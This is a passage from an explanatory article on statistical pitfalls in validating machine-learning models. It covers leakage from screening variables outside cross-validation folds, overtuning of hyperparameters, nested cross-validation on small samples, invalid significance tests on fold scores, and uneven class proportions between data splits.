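| Data | Accuracy when all samples help choose the genes | Accuracy when each fold chooses its own genes |
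|---|---|---|
| Colon, forward selection | 93.5% (3 genes) | about 85% (8 or more genes) |
| Leukaemia, forward selection | 100% (3 genes) | about 95% |
| Colon with shuffled labels, backward elimination | about 90% (8 genes), nearly 100% (128 genes) | 55% to 60% |

Ambroise and McLachlan report error rates, which the table converts to accuracies. The shuffled labels give the clearest evidence, since any accuracy above guessing must come from the procedure. Screening outside the folds gave almost perfect accuracy on these random labels. With screening inside the folds, accuracy dropped to 55% to 60%, below the 65% from calling every sample a tumour.

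The corrected figures for forward selection may still be slightly too high, because Ambroise and McLachlan first used all the samples to cut each dataset to 400 genes. They did this to save computing time, and they acknowledge that it introduces its own bias, which they expected to be small.

They also compared leave-one-out accuracy with accuracy on a separate test set. They split the 62 colon samples into 31 for training and 31 for testing, 50 times, with the same numbers of tumours and normal tissues in each half. They chose genes by backward elimination on the training half alone. Average test accuracy peaked at 82.5%, with 26 genes. Leave-one-out accuracy on the training half was much too high when it reused genes chosen on that whole half. Ten-fold cross-validation that repeated the gene selection in every fold came close to the test accuracy. When they trained on all 62 samples, the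 estimated bias of the leave-one-out score was smaller, but still 10 to 15 percentage points.

Some of the colon samples may have been mislabelled. When Ambroise and McLachlan removed six doubtful ones, the estimated bias almost vanished. They don't find this reassuring, because a classifier will look good with almost any genes once the samples that are hard to classify are gone. But the result, like the smaller bias in the leukaemia data, suggests that the bias is largest when the classes are hard to separate.

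A separate test set does not help if the screening happens before the split. An earlier study chose three genes using all the samples, including those later used for testing. It then split the samples at random 200 times, training on 95% and testing on 5%. Its average test accuracy was 89.3% on the colon data and 100% on the leukaemia data. Ambroise and McLachlan put the corrected figures at about 85% and 95%.

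### How common the mistake is

Screening on all the data is one kind of leakage. Leakage includes errors that give a model information during training that it would not have in real use, and errors that make its test unrepresentative. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) surveyed reviews that had looked for such errors in published research, and found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers.

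They have since extended the count on a Princeton University project page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. Its latest version, from May 2024, lists 41 reviews in 30 fields, which found errors in 648 papers. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they suggest that the count is a vast underestimate, because in many fields a systematic search finds leakage in most of the studies sampled.

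Most of the 648 papers had other problems, such as having no test set. Nine of the 41 reviews mention choosing variables on the training and test data together. Those nine cover 159 papers, but six also list other errors without giving separate counts. The three reviews that list only this error account for 72 papers. One found it in 23 of 41 genomics papers and another in 48 of 71 papers in clinical epidemiology. These reviews are not a random sample of science, and people may be more likely to audit a field they already suspect, so the proportions are weak evidence about research in general. The reviews do show that the mistake was still widespread long after the warnings of 2002 and 2003.

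### Repeating the screening inside every fold

The remedy applies Cawley and Talbot's rule that selection is part of fitting. In every fold, the researcher screens the variables again, using only the examples that are not held out. Afterwards she screens and fits once more on all the data to get the model she will use. If she has a separate test set, she must split it off before any screening.

Ambroise and McLachlan recommend ten-fold cross-validation over leave-one-out, which has less bias but gave more variable scores in their setting. They also tried the bootstrap, which repeatedly samples the data with replacement, runs the whole selection on each sample, and scores the result on the examples left out. The bootstrap's overall error was slightly smaller than that of ten-fold cross-validation, though it was more biased on the colon data.

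*VIP genes* describes a milder bias that can remain even when the screening is repeated. If a researcher screens on the training samples only but uses the validation samples to choose the best set of genes, the winning set's validation score will be too high, for the same reason that the best coin-flip rule's score is too high. Avoiding this bias requires nested cross-validation, which adds another layer of cross-validation.

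The corrected score also applies to the whole screening procedure, not to any particular list of variables. Ambroise and McLachlan expect that, with thousands of genes to choose from, the list chosen in one fold will share at most a few genes with the list chosen using all the samples. So a corrected accuracy of 85% is evidence that the procedure finds useful genes, but weak evidence that any given gene on the final list matters.

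Screening inside the folds corrects the reported accuracy but doesn't improve the choice of variables. On the shuffled labels, the chosen genes were just as useless for prediction with the screening inside the folds as outside. On the real data, the corrected scores showed that choosing genes had hardly improved the support vector machine. Its accuracy stayed about the same while backward elimination cut thousands of genes down to about 64, then fell sharply with further cuts.

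## Tuning a classifier on 64 examples

Repeating the screening in every fold stops the held-out examples from influencing which variables a model uses, but they can still influence its settings. When a researcher compares many settings by cross-validation and keeps the one with the best score, that score partly reflects how well the setting happened to suit the held-out examples. Cawley and Talbot measured the effect of repeating this selection over many steps of an automatic search.

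### A search that went on too long

The experiment used an artificial problem with two variables and two classes. The classes overlap, so even the best possible rule misclassifies 12.4% of new examples. Because the data came from a known distribution, a model's true error could be calculated numerically instead of estimated from a small test set.

Their classifier, kernel ridge regression, codes the classes as +1 and −1 and compares each new example with every training example. Its output is

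f(*x*) = *b* + sum over training examples *i* of *w*ᵢ × K(*x*ᵢ, *x*),

and the sign of f(*x*) gives the predicted class. K is a measure of similarity called a kernel. The weights *w*ᵢ and the constant *b* are parameters, which the procedure finds by solving a set of linear equations. The kernel in this experiment was

K = exp(−η₁*d*₁² − η₂*d*₂²),

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the differences between two examples on each variable. The hyperparameters η₁ and η₂ control how much those differences matter. Setting η₁ to zero removes the first variable altogether, so tuning these values is a gradual form of variable screening. A third hyperparameter, λ, sets the strength of regularisation.

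Cawley and Talbot first checked that this kind of model suited the problem. With 4,096 training examples and settings tuned on the true error, the model misclassified 12.5% of new examples, which is close to the lowest error rate possible.

They then generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples and tuned the three settings separately on each by four-fold cross-validation, fitting on 48 examples and holding out 16 each time. The selection score was the average squared difference between f(*x*) and the correct label on the held-out examples. The search adjusted the settings in small steps to lower that score.

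Averaged over the 1,000 datasets, the cross-validation error fell throughout the search, while the true error fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. The average increase was small, with both curves staying between 0.20 and 0.23 on a scale where an output of zero for every example would score 1. In one dataset that Cawley and Talbot plot separately, the true error rose much more, and stopping the search early would clearly have given a better model. These curves show squared error, which can rise even when no more examples are misclassified, so they don't directly show that accuracy fell. The thirteen benchmark datasets below are better evidence of that.

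### Why held-out folds stopped protecting the score

Cross-validation scored each example using a model that had not been fitted to it, so the score is a fair estimate for settings chosen in advance. But the search computed every score from the same 64 labels and used it to decide what to try next. By the end, the settings depended on all 64 labels, including those in whichever fold was held out.

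A simple approximation shows why the true error starts to rise. As with the coin-flip rules, the score is the true value plus a sampling error. Suppose there is one setting, θ, and that near its best value, θ₀, the true error rises by *k*(θ − θ₀)². Suppose also that the sampling error adds *s*(θ − θ₀) to the score. The score is then lowest at θ₀ − *s*/(2*k*). Moving from θ₀ to that point lowers the score by *s*²/(4*k*) and raises the true error by the same amount.

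Far from θ₀ the bowl is steep, so a step that improves the score usually improves the model too. Near θ₀ the bowl is almost flat, so the slope of the sampling error determines the direction of the step. On average *s*² is proportional to 1/*n*, so in this approximation four times as many examples would cut the loss to a quarter. Each additional setting the search can adjust adds a similar term to the loss.

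### Bias and variance of a selection score

Cawley and Talbot explain the problem by splitting a selection score's error into two parts. Let G(θ) be the true error of a model with settings θ, and g(θ; D) the score computed on a sample D. Averaging over many samples of the same size,

E[(g − G)²] = (E[g] − G)² + E[(g − E[g])²].

The term (E[g] − G)² on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far the score is off on average. The other term is the variance, which measures how much the score changes from sample to sample. Leave-one-out cross-validation has almost no bias, and researchers often cite this as a reason to select models with it. Cawley and Talbot argue that low variance is at least as important, because selection only requires the settings with the best score to be close to the settings with the lowest true error.

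Suppose two settings have true accuracies of 80% and 75%, and we choose the one with the higher score. If the scores are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 8 points, we choose the worse setting about 33% of the time. If the scores are instead 10 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, we choose the worse setting about 4% of the time, even though the expected squared error is larger (104 against 64).

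This works only because the bias is the same for both settings. If the second method scored the better setting 10 points too low and the other without bias, it would pick the worse setting about 96% of the time. So a biased score is safe for selection only when the bias is nearly the same for every candidate.

To see the effect of variance, Cawley and Talbot trained on one fixed set of 256 examples from the artificial problem. They used a simpler kernel, with a single η for both variables, and compared a fine grid of settings on separate validation sets of 64 examples. The average score over 100 validation sets followed the true error closely, so the scores were roughly unbiased. Scores from a single validation set were much less regular and often had several low points. Selection usually worked well, but some validation sets led to severely overfitted models and others to severely underfitted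 ones, so overfitting a selection score can produce a model that is either too complex or too simple.

With validation sets of 256 examples, the chosen settings clustered more tightly around the best ones, and fewer of the resulting models had a high true error. For a model with a true error of 12.5%, the noise in the measured error (its standard error) falls from about 4 percentage points on 64 examples to about 2 on 256.

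Averaging over repeated splits can also reduce the variance without collecting more data. In another experiment, Cawley and Talbot tuned kernel ridge regression on repeated random splits, using 90% of the examples for fitting and 10% for validation. With five splits or fewer, it did poorly against two similar classifiers, but with more splits it did about as well as they did.

### Thirteen benchmark datasets

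Cawley and Talbot next compared the two kernels on thirteen standard datasets, some real and some simulated. The simple kernel has one η for all the variables, while the flexible kernel has one for each. The flexible kernel becomes the simple one when all its η values are equal, so the best flexible model must be at least as good as the best simple one. The heart data have 13 variables, so the flexible kernel has 14 settings to tune instead of 2.

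They used 100 different splits of each dataset into training and test parts (20 for two of the larger datasets) and tuned the settings separately on each training part. The selection score was the sum of squared leave-one-out errors. The table gives averages for six of the thirteen datasets. Lower is better in the last two columns, and selection scores are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | Training examples | Variables | Selection score: simple → flexible | Test error: simple → flexible |
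|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 170 | 13 | 42.6 → 37.0 | 16.7% → 22.8% |
| Breast cancer | 200 | 9 | 70.6 → 66.8 | 26.7% → 28.8% |
| Waveform | 400 | 21 | 61.7 → 56.4 | 9.8% → 11.8% |
| German | 700 | 20 | 228.3 → 221.7 | 23.5% → 25.8% |
| Twonorm | 400 | 20 | 32.5 → 35.6 | 2.8% → 4.3% |
| Image | 1,300 | 18 | 74.1 → 44.5 | 3.0% → 2.2% |

Test error is the share of wrong predictions, so accuracy on the heart data fell from 83.3% to 77.2%. The simple kernel had significantly lower test error on most of the thirteen datasets, while the flexible kernel did on only one. On eight of the thirteen, the flexible kernel had the better average selection score but the worse average test error.

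The image data were an exception, with the flexible kernel improving the selection score by 40% and cutting the test error by about a quarter. This was the largest training set, and some of its variables are probably much more useful than others, so the gain from weighting them separately outweighed the harm from tuning 19 settings. Size alone can't explain the improvement, because the flexible kernel did worse on the German data, which had 700 examples.

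Twonorm is a different kind of exception because the flexible kernel had both a worse selection score and a worse test error than the simple kernel. A perfect search would have given the flexible kernel a selection score at least as good, since the simple kernel's settings were also available to it. The search probably got stuck while adjusting 21 settings at once, so this result is not clear evidence of overfitting.

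The problem also occurs without cross-validation. Cawley and Talbot repeated the comparison with Gaussian process classifiers, which they tuned by maximising the Bayesian evidence, the probability a model assigns to the training labels, averaged over the possible values of its parameters. The simple kernel again often did better. On the heart data, the flexible kernel improved the evidence but raised test error from 16.7% to 19.8%.

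### Remedies and their limits

Cawley and Talbot recommend treating this problem much like overfitting in training. The obvious remedy is to stop the search early. Stopping after 30 to 40 steps would have been about right on average in the artificial problem, but a researcher with one real dataset can't see how the true error changes during the search. She could hold back more examples to estimate when it starts to rise, though that would leave fewer for fitting and tuning.

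She could also add a penalty for more extreme settings to the selection score, so that the search chooses them only if they bring a larger improvement, much like requiring a new coin-flip rule to win by three examples. In earlier work, Cawley and Talbot found that this helped somewhat with kernel settings. But it is hard to decide what to penalise, because many modern methods have settings with no clear relation to complexity.

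Instead of relying on the single best-scoring setting, a researcher can average several good settings or the predictions of several models. Cawley and Talbot's experiments support this indirectly. On new samples from the artificial problem, they tuned the settings on five separate training sets of 64 examples and took the median of each setting. Models with the median settings had a lower test error than models tuned only on their own training set. The comparison was unequal because the median drew on five times as much data, but it does show that noise in the chosen settings was reducing accuracy.

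With very little data, it may be best to tune fewer settings or none. Cawley and Talbot suggest treating the kernel settings as ordinary parameters and leaving one hyperparameter to control the model's complexity. For very small datasets, they would prefer a fully Bayesian method, which averages over plausible settings in proportion to their probability. They also mention ensembles such as random forests, which combine many decision trees and can avoid the selection step. But it is often harder to build expert knowledge into an ensemble than into a kernel.

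### Overtuning

Cawley and Talbot showed that tuning can go too far, but thirteen datasets and one family of models say little about how often it does. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied this using published records of tuning runs from seven earlier projects. They call the best-scoring setting found so far the incumbent, and define

overtuning = test error of the current incumbent − lowest test error of any incumbent so far.

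To compare different problems, they divide overtuning by the most that tuning had achieved:

relative overtuning = overtuning / (test error of the first setting − lowest test error of any incumbent so far).

Suppose the first setting has a test error of 30%, a later incumbent reaches 22%, and the final one has 26%. Overtuning is 4 points, and relative overtuning is 0.5 because the search lost half of its 8-point gain. A final error of 32% would give a relative overtuning of 1.25. Schneider and colleagues call any value above 1 severe, because the final setting then has a higher test error than the first.

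Overtuning can occur only if errors in the validation scores change the order of the candidates. It differs from a gap between validation error and test error, which can widen even while the chosen settings get better.

In about 38.5% of the runs, tuning never improved test performance by more than a tenth of a percentage point (or the equivalent on other measures). Schneider and colleagues excluded these runs because dividing by such a small gain would make relative overtuning meaningless. Of the remaining runs, about 60% had no overtuning, about 70% lost none or less than a tenth of their gain, and about 10% had severe overtuning. The runs with severe overtuning make up about 6% of all runs, though some of the excluded runs may also have ended worse than they began.

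The averages hide large differences between the projects. One had almost no overtuning, while two had some in more than half of runs and severe overtuning in more than 15%. Part of the mild overtuning is probably measurement noise, because Schneider and colleagues had to use measured test errors. The lowest of several noisy errors tends to be too low, for the same reason that the best coin-flip score is too high.

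### What made overtuning more or less likely

One of the seven projects systematically varied the amount of data, the learning method and the validation method on ten two-class problems. Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 of its runs, each testing 500 random settings. The table converts their statistical estimates into percentages and multiples. Elastic Net is a linear model with built-in regularisation, and CatBoost is a flexible method that combines many decision trees.

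| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Size of relative overtuning, when present |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples instead of 500 | 24% lower | 12% lower |
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | 47% lower | 34% lower |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of one validation set | 25% lower | 27% lower |
| Five-fold cross-validation repeated five times, instead of one validation set | 38% lower | 39% lower |
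| CatBoost instead of Elastic Net | 5 times higher | 15 times higher |

More data and repeated cross-validation both reduce the variance of the score, so these results fit Cawley and Talbot's explanation. The odds of overtuning also rose with the number of settings tried, but levelled off later in the search. The analysis assumes that each factor has the same effect regardless of the others, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate. The smallest datasets had 500 examples, about eight times as many as in the artificial problem. Overtuning is probably more common with a few dozen examples, but these runs didn't measure how much more.

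Stopping early helped less than the tuning curve might suggest. An automatic stopping rule reduced relative overtuning by about a quarter in runs that already used five-fold cross-validation. Schneider and colleagues point out that a search that stops too soon can miss settings that really are better. They also cite Lévesque's study of 118 datasets, in which reserving separate examples to choose the final settings made the results worse because it left less data for everything else.

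Another approach is to draw a new random split for each setting, so that the search does not depend on one unlucky split. Across all the runs, this slightly increased overtuning. But it helped in runs that used a single validation set and scored models by how well they ranked one class above the other. In those runs, the odds of overtuning fell by 23% and the search found better settings, even though the winner's validation score became more optimistic.

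The search method has a less consistent effect. Unlike random search, Bayesian optimisation uses the scores so far to choose which settings to try next. Schneider and colleagues found that overtuning was slightly more likely with two forms of Bayesian optimisation than with random search, but about a quarter smaller when it occurred.

Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025), in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, looked instead at the gap between validation and test scores. On 41 of 48 classification datasets, they found evidence that this gap grew during Bayesian optimisation for the settings the search proposed, not just for those it selected. Later proposals were increasingly fitted to the validation set, which differs from picking the luckiest of many unrelated candidates.

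On one large dataset, the winner's validation accuracy after 250 steps was too high by an average of 2.2 points with 500 validation examples and 1.3 points with ten-fold cross-validation. Test accuracy levelled off while validation accuracy kept rising, so the extra steps made the score more misleading without clearly making the model worse.

### Cases with little or no harm

When the validation set is large, overtuning can be very small. Agbaria (2026), in *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning*, tuned the training settings of four small language models on two yes/no text tasks. After 30 trials, average overtuning was about 0.04 percentage points on the task with 8,980 validation examples and 0.28 points on the one with 1,257. Bayesian optimisation led to more overtuning than random search in this study, which conflicts with Schneider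 and colleagues' finding about the size of overtuning.

Even tuning directly on the test set may do limited damage. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) measures the inflation in test accuracy as the test accuracy of the setting chosen on the test set minus that of the setting chosen on a validation set. In a master's thesis of the same title, Fregonara (2026) found that the inflation was real but often small on two classification datasets. In many cases, both methods chose the same model. The ranking of the models also stayed the same, although the accuracies were still too high as estimates of performance on new data.

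A narrow range of settings can also limit the harm from overfitting. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), validation and test error fell together during tuning, and no method overfitted enough to need early stopping. When the search covered only the settings of a given learning algorithm, both errors stopped falling at the same time. The paper attributes this to the limited range of settings rather than to overfitting.

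## Validation sets and nested cross-validation on small samples

Even when tuning doesn't harm a model, the best score from tuning can badly overstate the model's accuracy. Varma and Simon (2006) measured this in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, using artificial data with no signal, on which every classifier has a true accuracy of 50%.

### Tuning on pure noise

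Each simulated dataset had 40 samples, 20 from each class, and 6,000 features that imitated gene measurements and had the same distribution in both classes. Varma and Simon generated at least 1,000 datasets for each simulation and tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation. The first, shrunken centroids, assigns a sample to the class with the nearest average profile, after pulling both averages towards the overall average. Its one setting controls the strength of the pull, and so how many genes the classifier uses. The second was a support vector machine with two settings. They chose three genes for it again in every fold, so only the tuning used the held-out samples.

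They then tested each tuned classifier on 20,000 new samples. The table converts their error rates to accuracies.

| | Shrunken centroids | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Average winning cross-validation score | 62.2% | 58.3% |
| Average accuracy on new samples | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Datasets with a winning score above 70% | 18.5% | 22.2% |

The paper's abstract gives 38% instead of 22.2% for the last figure, without explanation. By either figure, a researcher with one such dataset would have had a roughly one in five chance, or higher, of reporting over 70% accuracy from noise.

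If the 40 predictions were independent coin tosses, a score above 70% would occur only about 0.3% of the time. Tuning probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because cross-validated predictions come from overlapping training sets and tend to be right or wrong together, which spreads the scores out. The averages are better evidence of selection bias, because this correlation would not raise them above 50%.

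Varma and Simon give the same explanation that applied to the coin-flip rules. If *K* equally good settings have independent scores, each equally likely to fall above or below its true value, the probability that at least one score is too favourable is 1 − (1/2)^*K*, which is 97% for five settings.

Varma and Simon then used nested cross-validation, holding out one sample at a time and repeating the whole tuning procedure on the other 39. This lowered the average accuracy estimate for shrunken centroids from 62.2% to 45.8%. They attribute the shortfall below 50% to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but the data were pure noise, so a classifier trained on 39 samples would also be correct half the time. A more likely cause is that removing one sample leaves its class in the minority, which biases the classifier against that class. In a further simulation, where ten genes differed between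 the classes, nested cross-validation estimated the support vector machine's accuracy at 64.7%, when its true accuracy was 68.0%.

### Choosing a model and reporting its accuracy

A validation set improves the choice among fitted models. Adding questions to the clinic's tree always raised its training accuracy, but extra questions raise accuracy on records kept out of the fitting only if they capture a real pattern or happen to match those records by chance.

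Even though none of the models was trained on the validation records, the selected model's validation score is still too high because it is the highest of several noisy scores.

A test set corrects the reported accuracy. Because it isn't used to choose the model, it can't improve the model, but its score matches the model's true accuracy on average.

Neither kind of set creates information. Both only divide up the examples the researcher already has. Suppose she has 40 examples and, as in the earlier worked example, compares a rule that is right 70% of the time with a hundred coin-flip rules. The same binomial calculation gives these averages:

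| Use of the 40 examples | Accuracy she reports | True accuracy of the chosen rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choose on all 40 | 73% | 62% |
| Choose on 20, test on the other 20 | 57% | 57% |

Holding back the test half gives her a fair estimate of accuracy but lowers the true accuracy by 5 points. These rules have no parameters to fit, so relabelling the first 20 examples as a validation set would change nothing.

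### Nested cross-validation step by step

Nested cross-validation lets every example serve in the test set once. The idea is older than Varma and Simon's paper. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, their procedure is the same as one that the statistician Mervyn Stone had called "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice". With 60 examples, five outer folds and five inner folds, it works like this:

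1. Deal the 60 examples into five outer folds of 12.
2. Set one outer fold aside, leaving 48 examples.
3. Deal those 48 into five inner folds of nine or ten.
4. Fit each candidate on four inner folds and score it on the fifth. Do this five times, once for each inner fold, and average the scores.
5. Take the candidate with the best average and refit it on all 48 examples.
6. Score the refitted model on the 12 examples from step 2.
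7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for the other four outer folds. The average of the five scores is the accuracy to report.
8. To get a model to use, run ordinary five-fold cross-validation on all 60 examples and refit the winner on all 60.

Any variable screening has to be repeated within every fit. Steps 1 to 7 take 25 fits for each candidate plus five refits, so 20 candidates need 505 fits. Step 8 adds 101 fits, the same number that plain cross-validation would take on its own.

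As with screening inside the folds, the reported accuracy describes the whole selection procedure, because the five outer folds may pick five different candidates. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, point out that nesting does not change the final settings. Step 8 is plain cross-validation, so a researcher who skipped the first seven steps would end up with the same model.

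Petrowski (2021), in *Classifications based on response times for detecting early-stage Alzheimer's disease*, compared ordinary and nested leave-one-out cross-validation on data from 53 people. The classifier was meant to separate patients from healthy volunteers by the time each person took to complete writing and drawing tasks. Petrowski tried five ways of measuring the times and, for each, searched 12,700 combinations of tasks and settings. Nested cross-validation therefore needed about 35 million fits per measure. For four of the measures, the best combination had an ordinary leave-one-out accuracy between 85% and 91%. The nested estimates were 12 to 20 points lower, with one falling from 85% to 65%.

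The fifth measure scored 94% both ways, and the search selected the same tasks and settings in nearly all of the outer folds. This is good evidence that the search itself added little optimistic bias. But Petrowski singled out this measure after seeing the results for all five, so 94% is the best of five scores. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* treats this kind of choice as a separate source of bias. Nesting the tuning within each method corrects for the tuning, but not for choosing among methods afterwards. In theory, the choice of method could also go inside the nested loop, but the paper says this would take an extremely large amount of computation and calls for more research before recommending it.

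### Three designs for sixty examples

The error bars below are 90% ranges for a classifier with a true accuracy of about 75%. The figure for the split comes from the standard error formula, and the other two are interpolated between Varoquaux's figures for cross-validation.

| Design | Examples used | What the reported score estimates | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| One split into 36, 12 and 12 | 36 to fit, 12 to choose, 12 to test | Accuracy of one particular model | about ±21 points |
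| Plain five-fold cross-validation | 48 per fit, all 60 to choose | Accuracy of the winner, but too high on average | about ±12 points, around a centre that is too high |
| Nested cross-validation, five by five | 38 or 39 per inner fit, 48 per outer fit, all 60 to test | Average accuracy of the whole procedure when trained on 48 | about ±12 points, possibly more |

A single split is unreliable for choosing a model as well as for testing it. If two candidates have true accuracies of 70% and 60% and make independent errors, the worse one gets the higher score about 23% of the time on 12 validation examples and about 11% of the time on 60.

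Nested cross-validation estimates a slightly different quantity from the split, although it looks like the best of the three for a report. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to many different training sets better than it estimates the error of the model in hand. A doctor about to use one particular model would rather know that model's error. A single test set measures this, though only very roughly with 12 examples.

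Varoquaux's error bar of ±10 points for 100 examples widens to ±15 for 30 and narrows to ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000. To find the source of the noise, Varoquaux also ran cross-validation on a classifier that used the best possible rule and learned nothing from the data. The error bars were very similar, so most of the uncertainty came from having few examples to score, and rearranging the folds cannot remove it.

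### How the bias changes with sample size

Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, repeated the noise experiment with 20 to 1,000 samples. Each dataset had 50 random features, and a screening step removed some of them before tuning. In their version of plain cross-validation, they used all the samples for screening and tuning, and held out the test fold only when fitting the final model.

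Plain cross-validation scores were far above 50% on small samples and still visibly above it at a sample size of 1,000. Nested cross-validation and a single train/test split both averaged about 50% at every size. Their scores varied more on small samples, so any single result there was unreliable even though the methods were unbiased.

Vabalas and colleagues then moved one step at a time outside the folds. With the screening outside, scores were significantly above chance at every sample size. With only the tuning outside, the bias was much smaller, and was significant at 56% of the sample sizes for a support vector machine and 2% for logistic regression, a simpler classifier. This seems to conflict with the 8 points of bias that Varma and Simon found from tuning a support vector machine. One likely reason is that Varma and Simon searched a much wider range of settings. Vabalas and colleagues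 also found that a larger grid increased the bias for the support vector machine.

When Vabalas and colleagues made ten of the 50 features informative, accuracy measured by nested cross-validation rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% with around 700 samples. Plain cross-validation often gave perfect scores with fewer than 60 samples. Such scores would make small studies look best, and published results show this pattern. In 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autism, Vabalas and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70 between reported accuracy and the logarithm of sample size. Selection bias could produce that correlation, but so could journals mostly publishing the small studies that happened to score well.

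### Does splitting waste scarce data?

With a single split, holding 12 of 60 examples out of training can make the model worse, as the 5 points lost in the coin-flip example show. Petrowski also recommends three separate sets in principle, but uses cross-validation when a dataset is too small to divide.

Cross-validation avoids most of this loss of training data. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* explains that the models fitted in the folds are used only to estimate the error, and the final model is fitted to all the samples. The outer layer of nested cross-validation therefore adds computing time without reducing the data available to the final model. The reported accuracy may be slightly too low for the final model, because it trains on 60 examples and the models in the outer folds train on 48.

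A researcher who only wants to choose a model, not report its accuracy, can often skip the outer layer. Wainer and Cawley compared plain and nested cross-validation for choosing among 12 learning methods on 115 datasets. The two procedures picked the same method 62% of the time, and on average the difference in accuracy between their picks was smaller than the ordinary error in estimating accuracy. But each method had at most three settings to tune. Wainer and Cawley are less confident about comparing methods with very different numbers of settings, such as the simple and flexible kernels in Cawley's earlier work with Talbot. Even in this study, the method with three settings ranked first on average by plain scores but third by nested scores.

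### Treating folds as independent

Kearns and Ron (1997), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, warn against treating the scores from different cross-validation folds as independent measurements, even for leave-one-out. Any two training sets overlap heavily, and each test example also helps to train the models for the other folds.

Error bars that ignore the overlap are too narrow. In Varoquaux's simulations with 30 examples and 50 random splits, the usual formula gave ±3.4 points when the real figure was ±15.3. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 observations with 1,000 features and found that intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They correct the intervals by resampling the entire cross-validation. Bates and colleagues and *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026)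 also call this method "nested cross-validation", but it is meant to measure uncertainty, not to separate tuning from testing.

The same mistake affects comparisons between models. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, examined papers published between June 2020 and June 2025 in journals with an impact factor of at least 15. In 210 studies, researchers used scores from the folds to test for a difference between models and described the test clearly enough to check. Of these studies, 204 (97%) used a test that assumes the folds are independent, most often a paired t-test or a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The proportion was no lower in journals with stricter policies or in studies that shared data and code.

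To see what this does to false positives, suppose a paired t-test receives *J* differences in score between two equally good models. Each difference has variance *v*, and every pair has correlation *r*. Then

true variance of the average difference = *v*(1 + (*J* − 1)*r*) / *J*,

variance the t-test estimates, on average = *v*(1 − *r*) / *J*.

With ten folds and a correlation of 0.1, the true variance is 2.1 times the estimate, and the test's false positive rate is about 15% instead of 5%. Repeating the ten-fold cross-validation 30 times with new splits gives 300 differences. The true variance is then 34 times the estimate, and the false positive rate is about 74%. The rate rises because the test assumes the differences are independent, when the repeats add almost no information about the source of the data.

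Zeng and colleagues' simulations gave similar rates. They made two copies of each dataset, scrambled the same share of labels at random in each, and trained the same algorithm on both, so that neither model had an expected advantage. Averaged over 420 scenarios, the paired t-test had a false positive rate of about 19% with one run of ten-fold cross-validation and 77% with 30 repeats, and the rate approaches 100% as the repeats increase. Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues, in *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, compared two versions of one classifier, altered by equal and opposite random amounts. They also found that the versions were more likely to look significantly different with more folds and more repeats. A researcher could therefore get a significant result just by changing the cross-validation settings.

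Zeng and colleagues stress that the use of an invalid test in 97% of studies does not mean that 97% of findings are false. A large difference may still be significant under a valid test, and fold dependence does not bias the accuracy estimates. The consequences could be worse in staged selection, where a researcher might move to a new model only if it is significantly better than the old one. With 30 repeats and two equally accurate models, the new one would appear significantly better about 38% of the time, so the requirement would offer little protection.

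For small samples, Zeng and colleagues suggest a corrected t-test that assumes the correlation equals the share of examples in each test fold. With ten folds, this replaces the factor 1/*J* in the estimated variance with 1/*J* + 1/9, which stays above 1/9 however often the researcher repeats the procedure. Their alternative, SHARP, estimates the correlation by repeatedly splitting the data into random halves and running cross-validation on each half. It controlled false positives more reliably in their simulations. However, it would compare models trained on fewer than 30 of the 60 examples, and the better model at that size may not be the better one at 60.

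## Class proportions that differ between the training and test halves

If a researcher splits a dataset into training and test halves and the training half gets more than its share of one class, the test half must get less. This can raise a model's training accuracy and lower its test accuracy even if the model hasn't memorised any examples.

Suppose the clinic's forty patients include 20 for whom the treatment worked (class A) and 20 for whom it did not (class B). The researcher deals them at random into halves of twenty. The chance that the training half gets exactly *k* patients from class A is C(20, *k*)² / C(40, 20), which gives these figures:

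| Class A patients in the two halves | Chance |
|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 24.8% |
| 11 and 9, either way round | 40.9% |
| 12 and 8, either way round | 23.0% |
| 13 and 7, either way round | 8.7% |
| 14 and 6, or more uneven | 2.6% |

When a balanced two-class dataset of 40 examples is split at random into halves, about 34% of splits are at least as uneven as 12 to 8 within each half, and only a quarter are even. For a balanced dataset of *N* examples, the difference between the two halves in one class's share has a standard deviation of 1/√(*N* − 1), which is 16 percentage points for 40 examples, 5 for 400 and 1.6 for 4,000.

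### How class proportions enter the score

Suppose a rule is right on a fraction *a* of class A and a fraction *b* of class B, and that these fractions are the same in both halves. If class A makes up a share *p* of the training half and *q* of the test half, then

training accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*,

test accuracy = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*,

and subtracting one from the other gives

training accuracy − test accuracy = (*p* − *q*)(*a* − *b*).

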